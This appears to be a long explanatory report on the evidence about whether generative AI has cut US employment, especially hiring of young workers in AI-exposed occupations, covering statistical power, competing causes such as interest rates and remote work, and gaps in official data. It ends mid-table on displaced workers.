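Whether a null result is bounded or vacuous depends on how large an effect would matter. Meng and Chen took that size from a survey of how much time AI saves. Each quarter, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a national online sample of adults aged 18 to 64 about AI at work. People who used it in the previous week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, choosing from ranges from less than one hour to more than four. Everyone else is counted as saving no time.

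Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that generative AI saved 1.41 per cent of all working hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.17 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Over about the same period, the share of working hours spent using AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026). For an average employee on a 40-hour week, the later figures amount to about two and a half hours of work with AI and 52 minutes saved. At both dates, AI saved roughly 34 hours for every 100 hours people worked with it.

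Meng and Chen asked what would happen if employers turned every saved hour into fewer jobs, which they call full conversion. At the mid-2026 rate, full conversion would remove 2.17 per cent of employment, or about 3.4 million jobs. This is a reference point and not a forecast, because most employers probably use at least some of the saved time to produce more, and some of it goes to the workers.

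#### The occupation survey

Meng and Chen first looked for such a loss in the yearly occupation survey, comparing employment growth from May 2022 to May 2025 across 686 occupations. The May 2025 figures draw on six rounds of questionnaires. Meng and Chen put AI's share of working hours at zero in the first two rounds and at 3.0, 3.2, 4.1 and 4.9 per cent in the other four. The average is about 2.5 per cent, half the level of the latest round, and the time saved averages roughly 1 per cent.

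If AI use rises in proportion to exposure, full conversion would remove roughly 950 jobs from an occupation of 100,000 workers with average exposure (about 0.13 on Anthropic's scale). It would remove roughly 2,300 from an occupation of the same size with exposure one standard deviation higher (about 0.31). The difference is between 1.2 and 1.4 per cent of employment, depending on how much AI people were using in early 2023.

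The standard error of the measured difference is 0.76 per cent, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.1 per cent. Full conversion would have a much smaller effect, which the data would have had only a 36 to 46 per cent chance of detecting. Meng and Chen found that employment grew 0.7 per cent less for each standard deviation of exposure, with an interval from a 2.2 per cent fall to a 0.8 per cent rise. That interval includes both zero and the effect of full conversion. They calculate that the standard error would have to be 51 to 64 per cent smaller for the same estimate to rule out full conversion.

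#### The household survey

Meng and Chen then re-estimated two published comparisons based on the household survey, one from the Yale Budget Lab and one by Bharat Chandar of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Neither original had found a clear fall in employment in exposed occupations. To put both on a common scale, they used a simple model of how employment responds to AI:

change in log employment = −q × (share of the occupation's work time done with AI)

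For small changes, the left-hand side is close to the percentage change in jobs. If people in an occupation use AI for 10 per cent of their hours and q is 0.36, employment falls by about 3.6 per cent. A q of zero means AI causes no job losses. Full conversion means q equals the hours saved per hour of AI use, which is 0.36 for the Budget Lab's dates and 0.35 for Chandar's.

| | Budget Lab comparison | Chandar comparison |
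|---|---|---|
| Period | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Employment in exposed occupations, relative to others | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 95% interval | −5.0% to +7.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% |
| Largest q the data allow | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| q under full conversion | 0.36 | 0.35 |

In both cases the upper bound is above the benchmark, so neither comparison rules out that employers turned all the saved time into lost jobs. The Budget Lab result comes close to ruling it out. An earlier version of Meng and Chen's analysis, which first removed the 2015 to 2019 trend in employment, did rule it out, but its interval was based on 499 random resamplings of the data. When they increased the number to almost two million, the interval no longer ruled it out. The upper bound is now 0.38.

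The Budget Lab comparison cannot rule out full conversion, but it gives some evidence against it. Full conversion would have lowered relative employment by about 4.6 per cent. With a standard error of 3.2 per cent, there was only about a 30 per cent chance of a significant result if that had happened. Someone who had thought full conversion and no effect equally likely should lower the chance of full conversion from 50 to about 42 per cent on learning only that the result was not significant. But the estimate was a rise of 1.3 per cent, which is about five times as likely under no effect as under full conversion, and taking this into account lowers the chance to about 17 per cent. The comparison gives almost no reassurance about smaller losses. If employers had turned a third of the saved time into lost jobs, relative employment would have fallen by about 1.5 per cent, which is about half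 the standard error.

Weak data can also make harm look larger than it is. With a standard error of 3.2 per cent, a fall has to reach 6.3 per cent to count as significant. Full conversion would cause a fall of 4.6 per cent, so any significant estimate would exaggerate it by at least a third. The first significant fall researchers find in such data is therefore likely to overstate the damage, even if the damage is real.

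These bounds apply only to workers of all ages taken together. Some studies of workers in their early twenties report much larger falls, but Meng and Chen left those studies off the scale because they could not match the studies' populations to their own.

### What the calculation assumes

Meng and Chen present their bounds as conditional on a series of assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
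|---|---|
| AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure score | If they rise more slowly, the data allow larger losses than the bounds suggest |
| Each hour of AI use has the same effect on jobs in every occupation | A moderate average can hide occupations with severe losses |
| Displaced workers do not move into less exposed occupations | Each move lowers one group and raises the other, so the gap overstates the loss |
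| Nothing else affected exposed occupations differently | Another cause can hide AI's effect or imitate it |
| The mix of occupations in each group stays as it was in 2022 | The conversion from jobs to AI hours is off |
| The people in the time-use survey resemble those in the employment data | The full-conversion benchmark is too high or too low |

The link between exposure and AI hours is probably the weakest. Meng and Chen checked it across 22 broad groups of occupations and found that AI hours rose with exposure only 23 per cent as steeply as they had assumed, with an interval from −9 to 56 per cent. They do not treat this as a test, because averages for broad groups may not describe the occupations within them. But if the 23 per cent figure were right, the Budget Lab bound would rise from 0.39 to about 1.7, almost five times the full-conversion benchmark, and the null result would be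 close to uninformative. The bound would exclude full conversion only if AI hours rose at least 10 per cent more steeply than in proportion to exposure.

There is independent reason to doubt the link. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which tasks they use AI for and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences between occupations. They also found that measures built from chat logs tend to sort conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. Anthropic's scores come partly from such logs, which cover only its own products. In Meng and Chen's data, 379 occupations score zero, though it is hard to believe that nobody in them uses AI at work.

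The assumption that nothing else affected exposed occupations is nearly as doubtful. When Meng and Chen compared all 686 occupations with one another, rather than only within broad groups, employment fell by a clearly significant 2.7 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure. The same calculation for 2016 to 2019, before anyone was using generative AI at work, gives a fall of 1.6 per cent. In the household survey, employment in the occupations that Chandar's comparison treats as exposed fell by 3.9 per cent relative to others between 2015 and 2017, though this was within the margin of error.

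The benchmark is also flawed because it relies on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI, and they can only report on AI that they use themselves. If a company replaces its telephone support with software, jobs disappear without any remaining employee using AI or saving time. AI could therefore do more harm than full conversion implies. Meng and Chen also disclose that they chose which occupations to include after seeing the results.

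### How growing AI use changes the limit

AI's share of working hours rose by about half between late 2024 and mid-2026, from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent, and the time saved rose in proportion. The job losses under full conversion therefore also rose by about half, while the surveys' standard errors stayed much the same. Making losses that much easier to detect with a larger sample would mean surveying about 2.4 times as many households, or some 140,000 a month instead of 60,000.

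The table shows the effect on the occupation survey if the standard error stays at 0.76 per cent and AI hours rise in proportion to exposure. The second column gives the smallest q that the survey would usually detect. Full conversion is a q of about 0.35.

| AI's share of working hours, averaged over the survey's six rounds | Smallest detectable q |
|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3.0% (the May 2025 estimates) | 0.54 to 0.62 |
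| 4.1% (the level of late 2024) | 0.38 |
| 6.3% (the level of mid-2026) | 0.24 |

The survey could detect full conversion at an average of about 4.4 per cent. By a rough calculation, the six rounds behind the May 2026 estimates average about 4.5 per cent, so the release due in spring 2027 could be the first with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. This may be optimistic, because other changes have more time to accumulate in a four-year comparison than in a three-year one. Meng and Chen caution that their projections of this kind do not forecast when the data will be conclusive.

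As AI use grows, surveys can detect a smaller loss per hour of AI work, but the number of jobs that must disappear before the harm shows does not fall. A gap of 2.1 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure corresponds to a loss of about 1.5 per cent of all employment, or 2.4 million jobs, however much people use AI. Because that figure is an average over the six rounds, the current loss would be larger. If full conversion were under way, it would have removed about 3.4 million jobs by May 2026, almost a year before the estimates came out.

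Smaller effects take longer to show. Suppose employers turn half of the saved time into lost jobs and AI's share of hours keeps growing by about 1.5 points a year. The average over six rounds would then have to reach 8.8 per cent, which it would do in the May 2029 estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish those in spring 2030, by which time about three million jobs would have been lost.

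## Telling AI's effect from other causes

If the surveys eventually show a clear fall in employment in exposed occupations, economists will have to work out what caused it. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, eight months after the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in four decades. By then technology firms were ending a hiring spree that began in the pandemic, and many office workers had settled into working from home. Any of these changes could have cut jobs in software, finance and administration, where AI exposure is also high.

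### The exposure comparison

Most studies start from exposure scores. Many use a set by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated how much of the work in each occupation a language model could help with. Averaged over broad groups, the scores run from 0.07 for construction and extraction to 0.74 for computing and mathematical jobs. Researchers sort occupations by score, often into five groups, and compare how employment in each changed after November 2022. The basic estimate is a subtraction:

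estimated effect of AI = change in exposed jobs − change in less exposed jobs

If the number of bookkeepers falls by 6 per cent over three years while the number of care workers rises by 2 per cent, the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 8 percentage points. The advantage of this method is that a downturn that cut both groups by a further 3 per cent would not change the estimate.

The subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups' trends were parallel before 2022. They can also compare younger and older workers in the same occupations. If bookkeepers in their twenties and forties lose jobs at the same rate, the cause is probably not something that affects only beginners.

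### A gap among the youngest workers

The payroll company ADP handles pay for more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's monthly records on 3.5 to 5 million of them, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10 per cent in the three least exposed. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (89 rather than 110, where November 2022 is 100).

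Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew about 10 per cent. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them faster than others, so the gap among the young came from hiring. Young workers' basic pay hardly changed relative to other people's. The fall in young employment was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, while young employment held up where people mostly work on tasks with it.

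A 19 per cent employment gap among workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of occupations would barely affect total employment. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), this age group made up 7.4 per cent of a similar ADP sample in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found about 57 per cent of the age group in those occupations in their own sample, so the missing jobs come to a little under 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent, and employment across all ages in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 per cent.

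Brynjolfsson and colleagues have also changed the method behind their headline estimate. In 2025 they led with a gap of 13 and then 16 per cent, from a model that removed any shock common to a whole firm. They now lead with a simple comparison without that adjustment, which gives 15 per cent on data to July 2025 and 19 per cent on data to June 2026. The gap therefore grew by four points in eleven months, not the six points you get by comparing 19 with the original 13. After they improved the matching of job titles to occupations, the estimates that allow for firm-wide shocks became less stable, though they still point towards a loss.

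#### What the controls do to the estimate

To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed group of occupations with the least exposed and added controls for other differences between occupations. The table gives the results for ages 22 to 25, using firms with records back to 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Control added | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% interval |
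|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Controlling for education halves the gap. Whether this control is appropriate depends on why education matters. If schooling suffered in the pandemic and employers became warier of recent graduates, the smaller gap is closer to AI's effect. But generative AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. The data can't show which explanation is right, because none of the least exposed occupations has more than 35 per cent graduates, so there are few similar jobs to compare. With all three controls, the standard error is 5.7 points, which makes the minimum detectable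 effect about 16 points. The confidence interval includes both zero and the full original gap.

#### Checking against national surveys

ADP's clients are larger than average and include too many manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 per cent in the survey and 13.2 per cent in the payroll data. The interval around the survey estimate runs from a gap of 5.5 per cent to a lead of 1.1 per cent for the most exposed workers, so the payroll figure is well outside it.

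The survey and the payroll data both show a gap of more than 20 per cent in professional, information and financial services, but they disagree about education, health care and public administration. Part of the reason may be that the Census Bureau changed its population weights in 2024 to count more immigrants. Without weights, the survey's gap rises to 4.7 per cent, which is still only about a third of the payroll figure. Some of the payroll gap could also come from jobs that moved to firms outside the sample, such as new, small ones.

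Using the monthly household survey, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a relative shortfall of roughly 12 per cent for young workers in exposed jobs, after subtracting the change among older workers. But the number of young people in those jobs was almost unchanged. Most of the shortfall arose because other groups gained, which disadvantages young workers but is different from losing jobs they already had.

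### Other things that changed in 2022

#### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make expansion more expensive, and firms often respond by hiring fewer beginners. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, looked at unemployment-insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 for 22 broad groups of occupations. People in occupations highly exposed to AI are normally much less likely to be claiming unemployment benefit than people in other occupations. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. It stopped shrinking soon after ChatGPT's release, when any harm from AI should have been growing.

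The extra effect of AI exposure after November 2022 was large and highly significant when the analysis left out interest rates, so an economist who ignored them would have blamed AI. Once the analysis let interest rates affect exposed and unexposed occupations differently, the effect was no longer significant and explained almost nothing.

The test only weakly separates the effect of AI from that of interest rates. Rates rose through 2022 and 2023 and then stayed high for a year, so for much of the period both explanations predict nearly the same path. Benefit claims also come from people who have lost a job, whereas the payroll finding is about people who were never hired. To cover new graduates, who usually can't claim, Frank and colleagues used more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT appeared, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs most exposed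 to AI than earlier classes had. They were also getting fewer well-paid jobs of any kind, which suggests a general shortage of good openings.

Their graduate data could mislead anyone watching for harm in real time. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, a reversal of the usual pattern. Earlier classes had three years to find a first job and appear in the data, while the latest classes had much less time. When Frank and colleagues limited every class to the same twelve months, the reversal disappeared.

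Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, also blames interest rates, because job adverts in AI-exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. However, the payroll gap kept widening for more than two years after rates stopped rising, and controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes it. But that control is weak, because it is based on how occupations responded to monetary policy before 2020 and mostly reflects manufacturing and construction.

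The best estimate of how much interest rates matter comes from the Census Bureau's records of employers and their staff. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, while less exposed industries were stable. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to monetary policy, which would leave a fall of about 9 per cent due to other causes. These records cover nearly all employers, so they avoid the doubts about ADP's clients. But they don't include occupations, so a bank's receptionists and analysts count as equally exposed.

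The timing in Tucker's study supports AI as the cause more than the timing in Frank and colleagues' does. Hiring of young workers, including hiring to replace people who had left, dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and it did not drop in the same way for older workers in the same industries. Such an immediate drop is a little suspicious, since few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. By early 2025 the hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered, but mainly because it is measured against the number of young employees, which had fallen.

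#### Trends that began earlier

Tucker also found some signs that trends in exposed industries changed around the start of the pandemic, and the payroll data show this more clearly. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when office staff could work from home but waiters could not. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and by June 2026 relative employment had fallen by about another 17 points.

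Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal after the pandemic would have ended once levels were normal, whereas this decline continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against the pandemic being the whole explanation. But the average pace of decline hardly changed, from 0.45 points a month in the roughly 29 months to November 2022 (13 points in total) to 0.4 points a month in the following 43 months (17 points in total). These averages hide any variation within each period, and one cause could have given way to another. Still, the total decline from 2020 to 2026 alone would give little reason to pick out November 2022 as the turning point.

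#### Remote work

Working from home may be bad for beginners, because managers find it harder to supervise and teach people they don't see. One study found that software engineers who sat near their colleagues got 18 per cent more feedback on their work. The occupations that allow working from home are largely the ones exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (Lambert and Schindler, *The Broken Ladder*, 2026).

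A correlation that high can make one cause look like the other. If both are measured in standard deviations, a study that includes only AI exposure will find approximately:

measured effect of AI = true effect of AI + (correlation × true effect of remote work)

If AI had no effect but a given difference in remote work cut the share of new hires going to juniors by 5 percentage points, a study of AI exposure alone would still find a fall of 0.77 × 5, or nearly 4 points. If AI were the true cause, a study of remote work alone would wrongly show that remote work reduced the share.

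Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations in either predicted a fall of about 5 points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

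Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could in the payroll data and found the opposite, with AI exposure still predicting a lower junior share. They attribute the difference to the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and adverts, and defined juniors by position and work history, not age. The payroll data also show losses among young bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, few of whom work from home. Remote work can't explain those losses, but it could still account for a good part of the fall among young analysts and programmers.

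#### The end of the hiring boom, and more graduates

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic, and adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 before falling steeply. A US tax change also made developers more expensive from 2022, by requiring firms to spread the deduction for their salaries over five years. Neither the hiring boom nor the tax change can explain most of the payroll gap, which is almost the same without computing occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026), technology employment has fallen by only 0.7 per cent since 2023, and the industry employs about one in ten young graduates. The Institute thinks low hiring across the whole economy is the bigger problem.

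A general hiring freeze could look like harm from AI, because exposed jobs recruit more people straight from university. During a freeze these jobs lose their intake of 22-year-olds, while building sites and restaurants have already hired many of their workers at younger ages. If this fully explained the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, the gap should not appear in jobs that don't need a degree or among workers aged 18 to 21. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in both groups, although their figures for the younger workers are erratic.

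Rising numbers of graduates are a less convincing explanation. More graduates competing for the same jobs would raise their unemployment rate, but would not in itself reduce the number of young people employed in exposed jobs. That number could fall indirectly if more people stayed in education until 24 or 25 and started work later. Tucker mentions rising education as a possible explanation but does not estimate its effect.

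### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Most of the difficulties above come from using exposure scores in place of data on what employers have done. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to observe adoption directly by searching almost 200 million job adverts for roles dedicated to bringing generative AI into a firm's work. They counted any firm that had advertised such a role as an adopter. By March 2025, 10,433 of some 281,000 firms were adopters, and because adopters tend to be large, they accounted for about 16 per cent of employment.

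Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. In the first quarter of 2023 it began to fall at the adopters relative to the other firms, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing. The relative fall in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring, as in the payroll data.

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which cancels out shocks that hit everyone there, such as the loss of a big customer. They also compared AI adopters with other firms in the same industry, which cancels out shocks to juniors across that industry. They found no sign that junior staff at adopters were unusually sensitive to changes in interest rates. Remote work is harder to rule out, because firms that took it up may also have been quicker to adopt AI.

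They acknowledge that the fall came surprisingly early, and suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If so, some of the harm began before AI could do the jobs, and it might reverse at firms that overestimated AI. The comparison could then also understate AI's effect, because firms that had not adopted it may have been just as cautious about hiring.

#### The Danish registers

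The strictest test so far comes from Denmark, where researchers can link workers' answers about AI use to records of their pay. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to employment records. Their updated study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), reported that most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form and that workers said they were more productive, but that earnings and recorded hours had not changed. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent.

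The Danish result is useful because it rules out effects above a certain size, but the data end in late 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own. The study also follows people who had jobs, so it provides little evidence about those who failed to get one. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of the Danish work, young Danes in exposed occupations fared worse, much as young Americans did, but what happened at a particular firm was unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI.

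The American and Danish researchers found the same pattern by age but opposite results by firm, perhaps because they defined adoption differently. An American firm that recruits somebody to install AI has probably committed more money and planning than a Danish one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot. The American adopters may also have been on course to employ fewer juniors anyway. Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment in Hosseini and Lichtinger's totals levelled off from the middle of 2022.

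### The national picture

Researchers have found very little change in overall employment, whatever the effect on young workers. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) measures how fast the mix of occupations is changing. The usual measure adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring the signs, and halves the total. If clerks go from 40 to 38 per cent of workers and carers from 60 to 62, the measure is 2 per cent, the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. The Budget Lab found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, that the faster change had begun before AI came into wide use, and that exposure to AI had no visible relationship with employment or unemployment. A 2026 follow-up, which allowed for other differences between occupations, reached the same conclusion about employment.

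The measure is not very sensitive for this purpose. All the young people missing from exposed jobs in the payroll data would together change it by less than one point, and probably by even less nationally, because ADP's clients employ more exposed workers than average.

*AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a study by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, tests whether employment in occupations exposed to AI departed from its earlier trend, using data on 355 occupations from February 2015 to February 2026. Since November 2022, employment had grown by 5.6 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. For each standard deviation of exposure, employment was about 2 per cent lower than the earlier trend implied, and this shortfall was clearer in recent quarters than at first.

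The Australian estimate loses its statistical significance under two alternative exposure scores, and also when the old trend is calculated without the pandemic years. Many of the most exposed occupations, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators, had long been shrinking. There is also no sign in Australia of the American pattern by age. Employment has grown slightly faster among people aged 20 to 24 than among older workers, and unemployment among young graduates is low.

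The choice of exposure score doesn't always matter. The Economic Innovation Group (2025) tried five measures of exposure on US data and found much the same absence of harm with each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same loss among the young when they replaced their measure with five alternatives. The sample and the age group seem to affect the US results more than the score does.

### Three readings of the evidence

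#### The harm is already visible

Researchers using payroll records, government records and online career histories have all found fewer young people in work exposed to AI since about the start of 2023, and all attribute the decline to hiring. Interest rates alone are a poor explanation for a decline among the young, since a firm short of money has reason to cut spending on older workers too. The losses are concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks, and in the payroll data they are largest in the states that use AI most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online freelance marketplace where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. A move to remote work is unlikely to have caused these falls, since online freelancers already worked remotely.

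People who hold this view should change their minds if the gap closes while firms keep using more AI, or if a full count of jobs by age and occupation shows that the missing young workers found similar jobs at firms outside ADP's sample. No American agency publishes such a count. More results like the Danish one, in which young workers lost ground equally at firms that do and don't promote AI, would also weaken the case.

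#### There is no general harm yet

Total employment in the payroll data has grown, even in the most exposed occupations. The American, Danish and Australian studies of all workers found effects that were zero, small or fragile. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. They judged that AI had raised overall unemployment very slightly, if at all. A small or zero overall effect is compatible with the gap among young workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report, as their first finding, that they see no widespread displacement.

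The clearest evidence against the view that AI has not yet caused broad job losses would be a gap opening between experienced workers in exposed jobs, who have so far been safe, and those in other jobs. It would also count if the mix of occupations changed much faster than it did after office computers or the internet arrived. DEWR has said that a significant loss that also appeared with other exposure scores would strengthen its own finding. National totals react last, however, so they could miss early harm. Anders Humlum, whose results are the most reassuring, warns in RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) that headline figures will miss a transformation already under way.

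#### The evidence cannot yet decide

Jed Kolko, in a review for Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the findings so far inconclusive and thinks claims of harm to particular groups are premature. Exposure scores differ from one another and from measures of actual use. Occupations that rank high on them also differ from others in pandemic hiring, remote work, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrants. Kolko adds that research is biased towards questions for which data exist. Reassuring results call for the same caution, because a technology this new would probably take years to affect employment figures and would have changed by then. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen are similarly cautious about cause, writing in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible.

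Agreement on how to measure exposure would help persuade people who take this view, as would results that stay the same when researchers change the measure. Frank and colleagues want data linking individual workers to their employers' actual use of AI. Even such evidence may not end the argument. Anthropic notes that economists still reach opposite conclusions about industrial robots and still debate how many American jobs were lost to Chinese imports. A government that waited for them to agree about AI could wait decades.

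Few researchers holding any of the three positions would deny that young Americans have found it harder to get into exposed occupations since 2022, or that most other workers have been unaffected. They disagree about the size of the loss (estimates for 2022 to 2024 range from about 2 to 13 per cent) and about how much of it to attribute to AI. Tucker's figures and the payroll estimates that allow for education are both consistent with an AI effect of 8 or 9 per cent by 2025 or 2026, though remote work could account for some of that.

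### Four years without an answer

Hosseini and Lichtinger date the start of the harm to the first quarter of 2023, and Tucker to the weeks after ChatGPT's release. The first Danish paper, which found small effects, came out in May 2025. The payroll study and Hosseini and Lichtinger's paper came out in August 2025, 33 months after the release. In early 2026, some critics argued that interest rates were the cause and some that the decline had begun earlier. By May, Lambert and Schindler had argued that remote work was the cause. The payroll study's August 2026 revision answered some of these points, and Frank and colleagues responded in October. By December 2026, the dispute over cause was 15 months old and the claimed harm was 48 months old. If the decline really began in early 2022, as Frank and colleagues argue, the first paper came about three and a half years after it started.

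Slow publication explains very little of this delay. The payroll figures in the first version of the study were about a month old when it appeared. Most of the 33 months passed while the gap was growing and before anyone had published a comparison by age and exposure. Researchers have since been arguing about the cause. A graduate who was 22 when ChatGPT came out is now 26 and no longer in the age group under debate.

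## What official surveys leave out

Frank and colleagues called for data that connect individual workers to their employers' use of AI. The US Census Bureau already has data on both but doesn't routinely link them. Official statistics also leave out several other facts about AI and work, and publishing the existing figures sooner would not add them.

### Which employers use AI

The Census Bureau asks a sample of firms every two weeks, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, whether they use AI and whether they plan to in the next year. About a quarter of businesses now use it, and more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). By mid-2026, a much higher share of employed adults, 45 per cent, were using generative AI for work. The two figures are compatible because the Census figure counts a florist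 and a bank equally, while many people work for large firms, which are more likely to use AI. Some staff also use chatbots without telling their employers.

Firms can answer only yes or no, as Beech points out, so an estate agent who drafts adverts with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department. This makes harm harder to detect. If one in ten adopting firms of equal size cut a tenth of its staff and the others cut nobody, employment at adopting firms would fall by only 1 per cent, and a researcher comparing them with other firms would probably miss the difference. The Bureau's Annual Business Survey has more detailed questions, but they change from one round to the next. In 2023 the Bureau asked firms whether new technology had changed the number or skills of their workers, without separating AI from other automation.

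Linking these surveys to records of individual workers would close much of the gap. The Census Bureau builds such records from employers' quarterly wage reports, in a programme called Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics. Researchers can use them to follow a person from one employer to the next, with a lag of four to six months. Beech notes that the Bureau has not linked either business survey to these records, though it runs all three. If it did, economists could compare similar workers at firms that do and don't use AI, instead of inferring adoption from job adverts, as Hosseini and Lichtinger did.

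A link would still not show what caused a difference, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Lee (2026) warns in *Position* that labour shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in it. If an accountancy practice buys software because it cannot find enough clerks, its shrinking clerical staff would look like harm from the software.

### People nobody hired

A person who never got a job appears in no employer's records. The household survey does cover her, but the unemployment rate excludes her if she stops looking for work. In an invented example, 92 of 100 graduates have jobs and 8 are looking, so their unemployment rate is 8 per cent. Employers then hire fewer beginners, and among the next year's 100 graduates, 86 have jobs, six are looking, and eight have given up or gone back to college. The unemployment rate falls to 6 out of 92, or 6.5 per cent, even though six fewer people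 have work.

The share of the whole age group in work would reveal the loss, although that share also falls when more people choose to study.

Job adverts are a poor guide to hiring, which limits their use in finding missing vacancies. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18 to 22 per cent of online listings were for posts that companies never intended to fill. Employers also fill many real posts through referrals and internal promotion, without advertising them.

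Quarterly wage records are more promising because they include almost everyone who gets a first job as an employee, so they would show a fall in the number of first-time earners in their early twenties. However, most states do not require employers to report occupations, which is why Tucker could compare industries but not occupations. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, recommends that states add occupation, hours and place of work to these reports. Statisticians call records with these additions enhanced wage records.

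Enhanced wage records would be much more precise than the household survey. At current response rates, the survey reaches about 40,000 households a month, or roughly one worker in 3,500. An occupation with 400,000 workers, about the number of paralegals, would have about 115 people in the sample, perhaps eight of them under 26. Enhanced wage records would include nearly all the employees among those 400,000. Employers would have to match their job titles to official occupation codes, which is tedious and prone to error, though the Foundation suggests that language models could help.

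A growing number of states have expanded their wage records, according to Beech. Federal officials have little direct authority over what the states collect. A House Appropriations Committee draft for fiscal year 2027 recommends that the Department of Labor write common standards for the states. Even if every state agreed to them, it would take several years of filings to establish the normal number of first jobs in each occupation.

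### Why a job ended

Every second January since 1984, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has added questions to the household survey for people who lost a job in the previous three calendar years. The bureau's *Worker Displacement* (2026), published on 27 August, reports that 7.4 million people lost a job from 2023 to 2025 because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. The figure for 2021 to 2023 was 6.3 million.

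The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the most detail on the 3.3 million displaced workers who had been with their employer for at least three years. The table compares them with the same group in its *Worker Displacement* (2024).

| Displaced workers with at least three years in the job | 2021–23 | 2023–25 |
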